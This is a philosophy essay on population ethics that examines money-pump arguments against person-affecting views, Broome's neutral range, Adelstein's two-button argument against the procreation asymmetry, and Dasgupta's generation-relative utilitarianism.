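The usual objection to backward induction applies to this pump. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), notes that an agent who has refused the first offer still has two decisions ahead and may doubt that he will choose rationally. If he expects to accept only one of the remaining offers, refusing at the start leads to a slightly happy Alice and a cent. He prefers that to losing 98 cents, so the pump stops. Rabinowicz replies that in such a short series the agent could treat a refusal as an isolated slip. Dougherty answers that this won't hold for someone who had little confidence in his own rationality to begin with.

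Dougherty describes a money pump that doesn't use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and owns a pint of each. For a small fee each time, she can swap her vanilla for a strawberry, then a strawberry for a chocolate, then a chocolate for a vanilla. Each swap improves her holdings by her own ranking whether or not she makes the other two, so foresight gives her no reason to refuse. She ends with one pint of each and less money. The argument assumes that her taste for one flavour doesn't depend on how much of the others she has, and that accepting one swap doesn't influence her later decisions.

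This pump doesn't carry over to the creation of people. Suppose that, before any trades, Ana will not exist, Ben will be slightly happy, and Carl will be very happy. The agent accepts a cent to create a slightly happy Ana, pays a dollar to make Ben very happy, and accepts a cent for Carl not to exist. There is again one slightly happy person and one very happy one, and the agent is 98 cents poorer. But Ben exists with or without the trades, and he has gained something the agent values at more than a dollar, so by the agent's own view the result is an improvement. Pints of vanilla are interchangeable, but on a person-affecting view, it matters whether Ben or Carl gains.

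### Paying at the start

The pump that fits Alice best comes from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. They reverse the order of the offers and let acceptance, not refusal, end the series. The agent again starts without Alice and with no money lost. With Shah's prices, the offers are:

1. Pay $0.98 and keep things as they are, without Alice.
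2. If he refused that, pay $0.99 and have a very happy Alice.
3. If he refused that too, receive $0.01 and have a slightly happy Alice.

If he refuses all three, he keeps what he had for free.

He would take the cent at the third offer, so at the second he compares a slightly happy Alice and a gain of one cent with a very happy Alice and a loss of 99 cents. Alice exists either way, and he is willing to pay a dollar for the improvement, so he would accept. The first offer is therefore a choice between losing 98 cents without Alice and losing 99 cents with her. He is neutral about whether Alice exists, so he pays the 98 cents.

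As in Gustafsson's Case One, backward induction always recommends a step that ends the series, so the usual objection to it doesn't apply. The agent isn't foolish to pay, given what he would do next. *Money-Pump Arguments* says that the fault in such cases lies in the preferences that prevent the agent from securing the free option.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the series so that the exploiter can take any amount of money. In the Alice trades, every three offers added at the front raise the opening payment by 98 cents, as long as the agent still values Alice's improvement at more than a dollar. With about three million offers, the agent would accept the first offer and pay a million dollars.

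### Views that refuse a trade

Most views that philosophers defend escape Shah's original pump. Thornley made this point in a reply to Shah, going through four families of views. The last column adds where each agent would stop if a refusal ends the series.

| View | Trade refused | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimising | first | a slightly happy Alice falls short of what she could have had, and nobody is harmed if she never exists | no Alice, $0 |
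| Presentism | second | Alice does not exist yet | slightly happy Alice, +$0.01 |
| Necessitarianism | second | Alice's existence still depends on the agent | slightly happy Alice, +$0.01 |
| Actualism | third (may refuse) | if the agent refuses, Alice will exist, so she counts | very happy Alice, −$0.99 |

An actualist who completed all three trades would have made a mistake at the second, by paying a dollar for the welfare of someone who was never going to exist.

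The necessitarian avoids this loss only by looking ahead. Within the second trade alone, Alice will exist whether or not he pays, so a myopic necessitarian would count her welfare, pay the dollar and then accept a cent in exchange for her never existing.

Foresight may not save him from the reversed offers either. At the second offer, he knows he would accept the third, so Alice will exist whatever he chooses now. He therefore counts her and would pay for the improvement. Reasoning back to the first offer, where her existence is still optional, he pays the 98 cents. He can avoid this by counting only people who exist on every path still open to him, including paths he knows he won't take. An early version of Shah's post noted a drawback of this strict test, that in practice hardly anyone passes it except people already alive.

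Lukas Gloor, another of Shah's readers, would refuse the first trade on grounds close to the harm-minimiser's. Gloor imagines a selfish millionaire who accepts $1,000 to have a child and then raises her on what a household in the poorest tenth of Americans could spend. That seems bad, because he could have given her far more. A poor family that has a child and devotes everything to her does nothing wrong, though her life is no better. On this view, whether creating a slightly happy Alice is acceptable depends on whether a very happy Alice was also possible.

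One could instead make the everyday intuition one-sided, so that adding a happy person is neutral but going from a happy person to no person is a loss. In the discussion of *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, Shah grants that this view is safe from money pumps, because it never accepts a trade that lowers total welfare. But its verdicts depend on the starting point we choose. On this view, preventing human extinction matters enormously if we describe it as stopping a move from many happy people to none, and hardly at all if we describe it as a move from none to many.

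Shah accepts that the published views avoid the pump, and adds that someone new to population ethics found presentism, necessitarianism and harm-minimising all ridiculous, and found the view the pump targets more intuitive. One person's reaction is weak evidence. Thornley seems justified in concluding that the pump gives people with the everyday intuition a reason to adopt a more careful person-affecting view, and that persuading them to abandon such views altogether would take other arguments.

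### If Alice is born between the trades

So far all the trades have come before Alice's birth. St. Jules instead places her birth between the first and second trades. The third trade is then impossible, since nobody can arrange for a living person never to have existed.

A presentist changes his mind about the second trade once Alice is born. Before the birth, he ranks a slightly happy Alice and a gain of one cent first, no Alice and no gain or loss second, and a very happy Alice and a loss of 99 cents last. After the birth, Alice counts too, and he would rather pay the dollar to make her very happy than leave her slightly happy.

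| Strategy | What the presentist does | Money | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | takes the cent, then pays the dollar | −$0.99 | very happy |
| Sophisticated | foresees paying and refuses the cent | $0 | never exists |
| Resolute | takes the cent and refuses to pay | +$0.01 | slightly happy |

The naive presentist ends up a cent poorer than Shah's original victim, but he has not fallen for a money pump. He isn't back where he started, because a very happy new person now exists. His dollar bought her something, and he would spend it again. He has lost only according to the ranking he held before the birth. The same is true of the agency that created Ned and then divided the land.

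*Money Pump with Foresight* describes a couple in which the wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while the husband prefers *z* to *y*. Neither ranking is circular, yet an exploiter can drain their joint account by trading *x* for *y* with the wife, *y* for *z* with the husband, and *z* for *x* with the wife again. The presentist's evaluations before and after Alice's birth are like the couple's rankings, except that the exploiter can't return to the first one, because once Alice is alive the presentist would no longer sell her existence for a cent.

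Ben Millwood, in a later reply to Shah, objects that the presentist changes his mind without learning anything new. If someone offers the presentist the second trade while Alice's mother is in labour, he has to ring the hospital to find out whether it is worth taking. If he made the trade ten years ago, he was mistaken if Alice is now eight but not if she is twelve. St. Jules answers that only presentists have this problem in Millwood's example. A necessitarian changes his mind in a similar way when it is not yet settled which child will be born, but unlike the presentist, he learns something new, which is who the child is.

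The presentist can also lose money for nothing. In Shah's early version, someone harms a baby just before its birth, as a side effect of something else, and undoes the harm just after. Adding prices turns this into a money pump. Suppose Alice will certainly be born and will be very happy. Before the birth, the presentist accepts a cent to make her only slightly happy, and afterwards he pays a dollar to restore her happiness. Alice ends up as happy as she would have been anyway, and he is 99 cents poorer, which is worse by both of his rankings. St. Jules points out that a presentist with foresight would avoid this loss by refusing the cent.

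But foresight can also lose a presentist money. Suppose Alice will certainly be born and be slightly happy, and that after her birth the presentist will be able to make her very happy for a dollar. Before the birth, someone offers to remove that option for 98 cents. A sophisticated presentist foresees that he would spend the dollar on Alice, who doesn't yet count, so he pays the 98 cents to prevent it. He could have had a slightly happy Alice for free, and after her birth he will regret both the money and the lost chance to help her. A resolute presentist would decline both trades, keeping his money and leaving Alice slightly happy. A necessitarian would count Alice from the start, so he would turn down the 98-cent offer and later pay the dollar.

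Millwood also objects to this kind of self-obstruction. St. Jules sees little wrong with it, and gives the example of someone who stays childless because a child would require more effort than they want to give. Nobody is worse off, since the child never exists. That defence works for the sophisticated presentist who refuses to create Alice, but not for the one who pays the 98 cents. In his case, Alice will be born whatever he does, and she loses the better life he would have given her.

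## Giving up one good life, then creating a slightly worse one

Shah's trades depend on the view that creating Alice and not creating her are equally good. Broome (2005) argues in *Should We Value Population?* that neutrality about new people can't mean this if it covers more than one level of welfare. Suppose it is neutral to have a child with a welfare of 100, and also neutral to have the same child with a welfare of 90. If neutral means equally good, each is as good as having no child, so they are as good as each other. But a welfare of 90 is worse for the child and no better for anyone else.

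Adding a miserable life is bad, and some people think adding a superb one is good, but most people think adding a life is neutral across a wide range of welfare levels in between, not just at a single level. Broome calls this the neutral range. Economists' practice reflects the same attitude. Broome knows of no economist who has counted the welfare of survivors' future descendants when valuing road safety.

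On the alternative view, creating someone within the range is incomparable with not creating her, so a small improvement to either option need not make it better than the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kay thinks neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course is better than the other. If they were equally good, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course, but it doesn't.

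### Two permissible steps

A couple have a frozen embryo and an appointment at a clinic to implant it. If they keep the appointment, their daughter Ivy will have a welfare of 100. If they cancel, the clinic will offer them one later date, when a complication would leave Ivy, the same child, with a welfare of 90. The couple's own welfare is the same whatever they do, and both of Ivy's possible welfare levels are in the neutral range.

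The couple may cancel, because having no child is not worse than having Ivy at 100. They may then accept the later date, because having Ivy at 90 is not worse than having no child. If they do both, Ivy gets 90 when she could have had 100. Abraham's journey to the mountain had the same structure. Unlike the addict or the island agency, the couple never change their ranking, but they go wrong because it is incomplete.

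| How the couple choose | Where they may end up |
|---|---|
| Myopic | Ivy at 100, no child, or Ivy at 90 |
| Naive | Ivy at 100, no child, or Ivy at 90 |
| Sophisticated, expecting to accept the later date | Ivy at 100 |
| Sophisticated, expecting to refuse it | Ivy at 100 or no child |
| Resolute | Ivy at 100 or no child |

The myopic couple assume that cancelling means having no child, and compare only that outcome with Ivy at 100. The naive couple compare whole plans and reject the one that ends with Ivy at 90, because keeping the appointment is better. They may set out to have no child, but when the clinic rings with the later date, their ranking does not require them to refuse.

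A sophisticated couple who expect to accept the later date see that they are choosing between 100 and 90, so they keep the appointment. But they may not be able to predict their answer to the clinic by backward induction, since either answer would be permissible. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, consider an agent who expects to choose arbitrarily at the later node. The uncertain prospect of going to that node may itself be incomparable with the option the agent already has. The agent is then permitted to go and may end up with the worst outcome, so foresight alone doesn't protect Ivy.

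### Caution and what it costs

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson fills the gap with a precautionary principle. Under this principle, a step is irrational if it could lead, through choices that are not themselves irrational, to something worse than what the agent can have now, and couldn't lead to anything better. Cancelling the appointment is such a step because it could lead to Ivy at 90, and neither possible result is better than Ivy at 100.

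Gustafsson's argument for the precaution starts from a couple who cancel and then accept. Their mistake must have been cancelling, because when they accepted, the only alternative was having no child, which they don't rank above having Ivy at 90. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does afterwards, so cancelling was irrational for every couple in this position, even one that was certain it would refuse the later date.

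This way of being safe has a serious drawback for a person-affecting view, because the couple must now have Ivy. If the clinic had offered no later date, they could have cancelled and stayed childless, which is the freedom the view was supposed to protect. They lose that freedom because they have an extra option that they could simply decline.

Caution also opens the way to a stronger pump. Gustafsson concedes that the two-step version is a poor scheme for an exploiter, because the agent may decline the second trade. His Precaution Money Pump removes that escape. Adapted to Ivy, it gives the couple up to four choices:

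1. Have Ivy at 95, or go on.
2. Have Ivy at 90, or go on.
3. Have no child, or go on.
4. Have Ivy at 100, or have no child and pay a $100 fee.

The couple could give Ivy 100 without paying anything by going on three times and then choosing to have her. But if having no child and paying the fee is incomparable with having Ivy at 100, they might do either at the fourth choice. Going on at the third choice therefore risks the fee and can't lead to anything better than having no child for free, so a cautious couple would stop there. The second choice is then between Ivy at 90 and no child, and they might take either. Going on at the first choice might therefore lead to Ivy at 90, which is worse than 95, and couldn't lead to anything better than 95, so they accept 95. Being cautious now requires them to give up five units of Ivy's welfare for nothing, even though they knew every offer in advance.

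Gustafsson considers the objection that some outcomes can't be made slightly worse, such as one in which the agent never exists. This objection doesn't apply here, because the couple exist whether or not Ivy does, and they can always lose $100.

### Remembering what one turned down

The essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the claim that advanced artificial agents must end up with complete preferences. It proposes a simpler defence, under which an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a couple who cancelled Ivy at 100 may stay childless but must not have her at 90.

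The rule never makes an agent act against a preference if the agent's preferences are transitive and the agent knows all the offers in advance. For the rule to do so here, the couple would have to refuse Ivy at 90 in favour of an outcome they ranked below it. That outcome would also be worse than Ivy at 100, so everything they could reach by cancelling would be worse than keeping the appointment, and with foresight they would not have cancelled. A couple who cancelled without knowing about the later date might find that every remaining option was worse than the one they had given up.

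According to the essay, the rule makes an agent immune to every money pump for incomplete preferences, which seems slightly too strong. In the four-choice version, a couple who are sure they would end up childless could accept Ivy at 95 straight away, because they have turned nothing down yet and 95 is incomparable with the outcome they expect. Under the rule they don't have to accept, but to exclude accepting they must also consider the better outcome they could still reach.

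Under Rabinowicz's wise choice, as Kollin and colleagues state it, a plan is permissible if the agent never has a reason to abandon it along the way and its result is no worse than that of any other plan that passes this test. The agent has a reason to abandon a plan at a node if another plan that passes the test is still open there and leads to something better.

Keeping the appointment passes. Cancelling and staying childless also passes, because the couple have no better plan at either step. Cancelling and then having Ivy at 90 fails at the first step, because they could have kept the appointment. In the four-choice version, wise choice permits having Ivy at 100, or having no child and paying no fee, and excludes the other three outcomes. The couple are still free not to have a child, which caution ruled out, and they never choose something they rank below an alternative.

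Kollin and colleagues use wise choice to defend a theory about charitable giving. A donor may know that malaria nets save more lives than granting wishes to sick children, but have no idea which gift is better for people in the far future. Under their theory, the donor can set aside the beneficiaries she is clueless about. Because she sets aside different people in different comparisons, the theory can rank options in a circle, which exposes her to cyclical pumps. They therefore first apply the test for abandoning a plan, using the donor's incomplete ranking with everyone included, and then use the theory to choose among the remaining plans.

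This blocks the pump, but in their worked case the donor must choose an outcome that the theory ranks below one she could have had at the first step. They accept this because they think the test takes precedence. They also suspect that their version gives poor results in some cases where the donor could gather more information. The couple's problem is easier because their ranking has a gap but no circle, so wise choice never requires them to go against it.

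### Whether a lost option should matter

Both defences violate separability, because they allow a couple to have Ivy at 90 if they never had the chance to have her at 100, but not if they had that chance and cancelled. Wide views make permissibility depend on the past in a similar way when the two lives would belong to different children.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* turns this dependence into a contradiction. Imagine two couples who now face the same choice between no child and Ivy at 90. The Greens earlier turned down Ivy at 100. The Browns earlier turned down the chance to have no child and receive a $100 refund, and the refund has since lapsed. If the Greens now have Ivy, or the Browns now cancel, they end up with something worse than they could have had. Three principles, each plausible, can't all hold here:

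- Knowingly carrying out a series of choices that ends in a worse outcome than another available series is less rational than carrying out one that doesn't.
- If one series is less rational than another, some single choice in it must be to blame.
- A single choice can be less rational than its alternative only because of how the options now available compare.

Together they imply that having no child must compare favourably with having Ivy at 90 for the Greens and unfavourably for the Browns, although the two outcomes are the same for both. The paper rejects the first principle and concludes that people who pump themselves in this way are no less rational for it. It argues that rejecting the third would amount to the sunk cost fallacy. If a half-built canal would not be worth finishing had nature dug the first half, the fact that someone paid for that half does not make it worth finishing.

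The comparison with the canal is not quite fair. Someone who finishes the canal because of past spending chooses a worse option, but the Greens don't when they refuse to have Ivy at 90. The paper anticipates this reply and answers that an agent may use a lost option to break a tie but can't be required to. Gustafsson makes much the same objection to requiring people to keep to their plans unless they prefer to depart from them. When the Greens decided to have no child, their only reason for not planning on Ivy at 90 was that they could have had her at 100, and that reason disappeared once the appointment was gone.

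If they are right, a couple who follow the rule are safe and do nothing irrational, but a couple who ignore it do nothing irrational either. That may be enough for an agent who only wants to avoid being exploited, but it is less satisfying for the couple's daughter, Ivy. In the standard money pumps, the agent loses his own money, but here the couple lose nothing and Ivy has 90 instead of 100. They can truthfully tell her that by the later date the only alternative was for her never to exist. She can answer that they knew about both dates when they cancelled, and could have given her 100 without making anyone worse off. Showing that each step was rational doesn't answer that complaint.

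### Losses that a new life cancels

Broome's main objection to treating neutrality as incomparability doesn't involve a series of choices. Rabinowicz's *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) sets it out with four possible worlds, in which levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range.

| Person | World A | World B | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eve | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
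| Cain | – | 1 | 3 | – |

World C differs from A in that Eve is worse off and Cain exists. If adding Cain is neutral, Eve's loss should make C worse than A, but it doesn't. World B merely adds Cain to A, so A is not better than B. C is better than B, because Cain gains more than Eve loses. If A were better than C, it would therefore also be better than B, so A is not better than C. C is not better than A either. World D has Eve's loss but not Cain, so it is worse than A. If C were better than A, it would also be better than D, but C merely adds Cain to D. A and C are therefore incomparable. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because Cain's supposedly neutral existence cancels Eve's loss.

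The Precaution Money Pump relies on the same greediness. It requires that having no child and paying $100 be no worse than having Ivy at level 100 for free. By parallel reasoning, that follows if some higher level for Ivy, still within the neutral range, would outweigh the fee.

Broome also finds the incomparability unexplained. Familiar cases involve a clash between different values, such as patriotism and love of family, while adding a person seems only to provide more of the same value. Rabinowicz answers that two outcomes are incomparable when people may reasonably prefer either one, and that greediness is therefore acceptable. This is plausible for small losses, since someone who may reasonably want Cain to exist may reasonably want it even at a slight loss to Eve. It is harder to accept for losses as large as those in Broome's example, global warming, which he expects to kill tens of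 millions of people and also to change how many are ever born. If the change in numbers can cancel losses, we may be unable to say that the warming makes the world worse.

Eve's loss can be even more pointless when the choice comes in stages. A myopic planner in world A may arrange for Cain to exist at 1, then improve matters by moving to C, then cancel Cain's creation before it happens. That leaves D, where Eve has lost a unit and nobody has gained anything. Wise choice and the rule against choosing an option worse than one turned down earlier both prevent the last step. But both allow the planner to stop at C, where Eve has still lost her unit, because C is not worse than A.

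## Two buttons that together only create a happy person

Someone who puts existing people first can take two steps that each look clearly worthwhile but together produce a result they had no reason to want. In *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, Adelstein (2024) uses such a case to argue that we do have reason to create happy people.

An agent has two buttons. The first creates a happy person, Frank, who will live for 70 years, and gives a 70-year-old stranger one extra year of life. The second, which works only after the first has been pressed, extends Frank's life to 90 years and cancels the stranger's extra year. Each button seems worth pressing, but pressing both only creates Frank, because the stranger gains nothing.

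The name Frank comes from a later version in *It's Good To Create Happy People* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), which Adelstein published under a blogging name. In that version, the first button sends the stranger a vial of medicine, and the second redirects it to Frank before it arrives. The stranger never knew about the vial, so redirecting it doesn't take away anything the stranger already had.

### Three premises

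The argument rests on three principles.

- *Generative Improvement*: one should press a button that benefits an existing person and creates a happy one, even if the button described next will then become available.
- *Modification Improvement*: after that, one should press a button that withdraws the benefit and gives the new person, who is now certain to exist, a benefit many times larger.
- *Sequential Desirability*: if one should press several buttons in a certain order, one should also press a single button that has the same effects.

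The first two principles imply that the agent should press both buttons. The third implies that the agent should also press a single button whose only effect is to create Frank with a 90-year life. So there is a reason to create a happy person, and the procreation asymmetry is false.

"Should" here means what one has most reason to do, which need not be a duty. Pummer states the asymmetry as a claim about requirements in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, and a mere reason to create happy people wouldn't contradict that claim. The 2025 version makes the stronger claim that the agent is presumably required to press both buttons, and so would be required to press the single one.

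A defender of the asymmetry might say that one year for a stranger is too little to make creating Frank better than doing nothing, since the two may be incomparable. Adelstein answers by supposing that the first button gives an existing person 70 more happy years and the second gives Frank 300 more instead. The argument requires only that some benefit be large enough to justify pressing the first button and that a larger one justify pressing the second.

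These benefits might not exist if there is a limit to how well a life can go. Adelstein supposes that nobody's welfare can exceed 100,000 units, that creating someone with 10,000 units is worthwhile only if existing people gain 50,000, and that redirecting a benefit is worthwhile only if it becomes four times as large. Frank would then have to gain 200,000 units, which is impossible. But such tight limits are hard to believe when the example compares 70 years with 300.

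People who hold a view with a neutral range have a better answer. Suppose adding a person is good only above some level *b*, and Frank would start at a lower level *w*. If gains to different people trade off one for one, the first button is an improvement only if the stranger gains more than *b* − *w*. The second is an improvement only if Frank gains more than the stranger loses, so he ends up above *b*, where adding him is good on this view anyway. The larger amounts therefore refute only views on which no life, however good, is worth adding for its own sake.

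### What each strategy does with the buttons

A necessitarian counts Frank only once his existence is certain. At the start only the stranger counts, so pressing just the first button is best, and pressing neither is as good as pressing both. After the first press Frank counts too, and his 20 years outweigh the stranger's one.

| Strategy | Buttons pressed | Stranger's extra years | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
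| Myopic | both | 0 | lives to 90 |
| Naive | both | 0 | lives to 90 |
| Sophisticated | neither or both | 0 | never exists, or lives to 90 |
| Resolute | first only | 1 | lives to 70 |

The sophisticated agent foresees that they will press the second button, so for them, pressing the first amounts to only creating Frank. They have no reason for or against doing that.

Naive choice is harmless here because the stranger ends up exactly where they started, whereas on the island it left Mara worse off than if the agency had done nothing. It becomes harmful when the later step requires a sacrifice, as in one of Adelstein's extensions of the argument. A parent can create a child whose life contains 50 units of welfare and 49.9 of suffering, and can then take on 39 units of suffering to spare the child 40. A naive parent who has the child for a small benefit to herself ends up far worse off than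 if she had stayed childless. Adelstein accepts this result and concludes that there is reason to create anyone who will gain more than their creator loses. A sophisticated parent with a person-affecting view would not have the child.

Each strategy rejects a different premise. The naive agent agrees that each button is worth pressing when the time comes, so they have to deny Sequential Desirability. Adelstein thinks this is absurd, because the single button might work by lowering a paperclip onto the other two. St. Jules, in a reply to *I Have A New Paper Out Arguing Against The Asymmetry* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2024), doesn't find the denial very counterintuitive. A reasonable explanation for the denial is that a necessitarian judges the second button when Frank counts, but judges the paperclip when only the stranger does. Sequential Desirability is compelling for someone who judges both buttons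 from the same standpoint, which the necessitarian doesn't do. Even so, the naive agent has a reason to take each step in a series they had no reason to carry out as a whole.

The resolute agent denies Modification Improvement and withholds 20 years from Frank so that a stranger can have one year. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an agent who can't remember whether Frank came from the first button or would have existed anyway. A resolute agent would have to find out which before deciding who gets the medicine, even if someone had pressed the first button millions of years ago. It is hard to see why Frank's claim to the medicine should depend on how he came to exist, which makes the second premise the hardest of the three to reject.

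### Refusing a good act because another one follows

That leaves the sophisticated agent, who denies Generative Improvement. Adelstein calls backward induction perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, but raises several objections to it.

One of them is a dialogue in which someone plans to create a child by pressing a button, because this will also help a stranger. A friend offers to give the child 20 million times the stranger's benefit instead. The planner replies that the offer is good and that they would accept it if they were having the child, but that because of it they will not have the child. Adelstein finds this plainly irrational, and cites the philosopher Michael Huemer for the view that it makes sense to refuse an act because you would go on to do something you shouldn't, but not because you would go on to do something worthwhile.

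The planner sounds foolish mainly because "good offer" leaves out whom the offer is good for. Their reason for having the child was that it would benefit the stranger. If they know they will end up giving that benefit to the child instead, they no longer have that reason, and it isn't absurd to say so. The friend correctly adds that the planner doesn't have to take the offer, but this is advice to be resolute, and a planner who followed it would deny the child an enormous benefit.

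St. Jules answered the 2025 version along these lines. If the agent is certain to press the second button after the first, the only real options at the start are to press both or neither. Pressing neither isn't worse for the stranger, and it can't be worse for Frank because he would never exist.

St. Jules adds that if there is some chance the agent won't press the second button, the first is worth pressing for the stranger's sake. If that chance is one in a hundred, the stranger gains between three and four days in expectation. Oddly, an agent who might neglect Frank then has a reason to create him, while an agent who is sure to do right by him has none.

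There is also Frank's point of view. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, discuss a related problem for views that tell us to minimise harm. In a case they take from Jacob Ross, an agent has three options:

- Anne exists alone, with a welfare of 1.
- Anne and a second person both have 10.
- Anne has −2,000 and the second person has 1,000.

If harm is the amount by which people fall short of the best they could have had, the three options' totals are 9, 990 and 2,010, so the agent must leave Anne alone at 1. Without the third option, the agent would have had to choose 10 for both. The second person therefore loses a good life because a better one was possible, though only by making things terrible for Anne. Campbell and Kaczmarek imagine telling this person that not creating them was the only way to avoid greater harm to someone else, but the person would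 presumably still rather exist.

Frank could make a similar complaint about a sophisticated agent who doesn't create him because his life would be improved, but his complaint is weaker in two ways. First, the sophisticated agent is free to press both buttons, whereas the harm-minimiser must leave the second person out. Second, nobody would choose the third option in Ross's case, whereas the agent would press the second button, and pressing it affects what happens to the stranger. The first difference disappears if the first button also takes a day of life from the stranger that nobody can restore. The sophisticated agent must then not create Frank, even though the first button on its own would still have been well worth pressing.

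### Hoping to act wrongly, and ranking in a circle

Before pressing anything, a sophisticated necessitarian would most like to press the first button and then not press the second, even though they know that once they have pressed the first, they ought to press the second. Adelstein objects that nobody should hope to do something later that they shouldn't do.

This describes the agent correctly, but the preference comes from the change in who counts, not from backward induction. The naive agent has the same preference at the start, and the resolute agent acts on it. Someone about to leave one charity for a rival might hope that next week, in her new job, she will fail to claim a grant both charities want. That is awkward but coherent, because she will soon have different people to serve. The comparison helps only if morality can change whom we must serve as a new job does, and critics of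 person-affecting views doubt that it can.

Adelstein also argues that the reply violates a form of transitivity defended by Gustafsson, on which if A is better than B, and B and C are incomparable, then A is better than C. Let A be pressing only the first button, B pressing neither, and C pressing both. The agent ranks A above B and treats B and C as incomparable, so they should rank A above C. But after the first press, they prefer C to A. Adelstein concludes that the agent is vulnerable to one of Gustafsson's money pumps.

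The objection works only against an agent who holds all these rankings at once. At the start, the necessitarian ranks A above C, as the principle requires. When they later rank C above A, Frank counts, so they also rank C above B, and their ranking is not circular. To exploit them, someone would have to move them from C back to B by cancelling Frank's existence, which is already certain. The objection does apply to an agent like the one in Shah's pump, who has a single circular ranking. Adelstein recognises that someone who wants to keep transitivity must say that the evaluation changes after the first press. So a defender needs to answer only one of the two charges, either intransitivity or hoping to act wrongly.

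### Paying to have fewer options

Adelstein's most troubling objection concerns a choice between two ways of creating someone. One button gives an existing person 10 units of welfare, creates Frank with 10, and makes the second button available. An alternative button gives each of them 8 and leads to no further choice. The sophisticated agent prefers that each get 8, although both people would be better off with 10.

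Suppose the second button would take back the existing person's 10 and give Frank 100 more. The agent expects to press it, so the choice is between 8 and 0 for the existing person. Any amount above 0 is enough to decide this choice, so the agent would even choose a button that gave each of them 0.1. The existing person would then get 0.1 instead of 0, and Frank would get 0.1 instead of 110.

A necessitarian makes this choice only because they could also do nothing. If they had to press one of the two initial buttons, Frank would be certain to exist and would therefore count, so they would choose the path on which he gets 110. So an option they don't take makes an enormous difference to Frank.

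An actualist faces the opposite problem. If they do nothing, only the existing person is actual, and that person could have had 8. If they choose 8 and 8, Frank is actual too, and he could have had 110. They avoid wrongdoing only by pressing the first button and then the second, which leaves the existing person with nothing extra. So they must create Frank merely because the inferior button is available.

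This case fits a general pattern that Campbell and Kaczmarek describe in *The Parent Trap*. An agent can have no child, gain *i* units by having a child with a certain level of welfare, or lose *j* units by having the same child with *k* more units of welfare. If *k* is greater than *i* + *j*, actualism and similar theories imply that only the last option avoids wrongdoing, even when *j* is zero and the agent gains nothing from it. In the example with 8 and 8, *i* is 8, *j* is 0 and *k* is 102. The original two buttons also fit the pattern if the agent must choose among their three results at once, with *i* as one year and *k* as 20. An actualist can decline to create Frank only because the choice comes in two steps.

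Millwood raised a more general form of this objection in a March 2024 reply to Shah. He called it unreasonable for an ethical system to "deliberately frustrate its own future choices" so that it can't later pick what would then seem best. St. Jules replied that similar problems arise elsewhere, for example in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that case, a man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can tell whether he is lying offers to take him to town if he will pay on arrival. Once in town he would have no reason to pay, so he can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves him in the desert.

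If the man could hand over his bank card before they set off, he obviously should, even though he would later prefer to keep his money. So it is not unreasonable in general to frustrate one's own later choices. But once in town, the man would be glad he had handed over the card, because without doing so he would still be in the desert. An agent who pays to disable the second button before creating Frank may not be glad afterwards, because Frank could have lived 20 years longer. Whether Frank can complain depends on what the agent would otherwise have done, since the payment made his existence possible if they would have pressed neither button, but shortened his life by 20 years if they would have pressed both.

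St. Jules's other defence was the case of a reluctant parent who stays childless. That parent would most like to have a child and be a mediocre parent, but this isn't acceptable when they could be a devoted one. Only the parent gives anything up by staying childless, which they are entitled to do. With the two buttons, a stranger misses out on a year that the agent could have given them without making anyone who already existed worse off. The agent doesn't give it because they know they would give it to Frank instead.

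In the 2024 discussion, St. Jules argues that everyone, including total utilitarians, needs backward induction, because people who don't use it tend to do worse and others can exploit them. Everyone does need foresight, but it burdens some people more than others. A total utilitarian who knows all the outcomes ranks them the same way at both steps, so an extra option can never lead her to make a later choice she now regards as worse. She would therefore never pay to remove one.

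### The same argument without an agent

Adelstein also gives a version that only compares three worlds. Nobody makes a choice in it, so a strategy for choosing can't be a reply to it. In the 2025 version, the first press creates Frank with 100 units of welfare and gives an existing person 50. The second takes away the 50 and gives Frank another 100,000. If the world after one press is better than the original, and the world after two presses is better still, then by transitivity the last world is better than the original, which differs from it only in that Frank doesn't exist.

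Some philosophers doubt that "better than" is transitive over very long series of small changes. But Bentham's Bulldog needs only a weaker principle, that "better than" is transitive across three worlds when each step is a vast improvement.

This version is harder to resist because a defender can't appeal to what the agent will do later. St. Jules responds by rejecting a single impartial ranking of outcomes. On the person-affecting views St. Jules finds most plausible, how two outcomes compare can depend on which others are available. This blocks the argument, but it means giving up the ordinary thought that one future can simply be better than another.

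In a conference talk, Nakamura (2026) defends the asymmetry by appealing to consistency over time. Nakamura evaluates an act by the situation before it as well as by its outcome, which separates helping existing people from creating new ones. Creating a miserable person is then wrong because it conflicts with how things look afterwards, while declining to create a happy person is permissible. A similar test would allow the agent to press both buttons, or to press neither, since nobody would then exist who had missed out on 90 good years. It would forbid stopping after the first button, which is the only way to give the stranger an extra year, because by then the agent would judge that Frank should have the medicine.

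## Parents who know they will share equally with a child

In the economist Partha Dasgupta's theory, parents deciding whether to have a child give its possible well-being less weight than their own, but they know that once it is born they will want to share what they have with it equally. Dasgupta calls this view Generation-Relative Utilitarianism in *Birth and Death*. He finds that it favours smaller populations with a higher standard of living than classical utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being in full.

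The formula, as Maskin restates it in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, covers a whole generation. Let *N₀* be the number of existing people and *N₁* the number they create. Everyone then gets an equal share *C* of what there is to consume, which gives each person a well-being of *U(C)*. The weight of a possible person is *t*, somewhere between 0 and 1. The existing people choose *N₁* to maximise

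*N₀ U(C) + t N₁ U(C)*

Each extra person adds a term to the sum but makes everyone's share smaller. If *t* is 1, the formula is classical utilitarianism.

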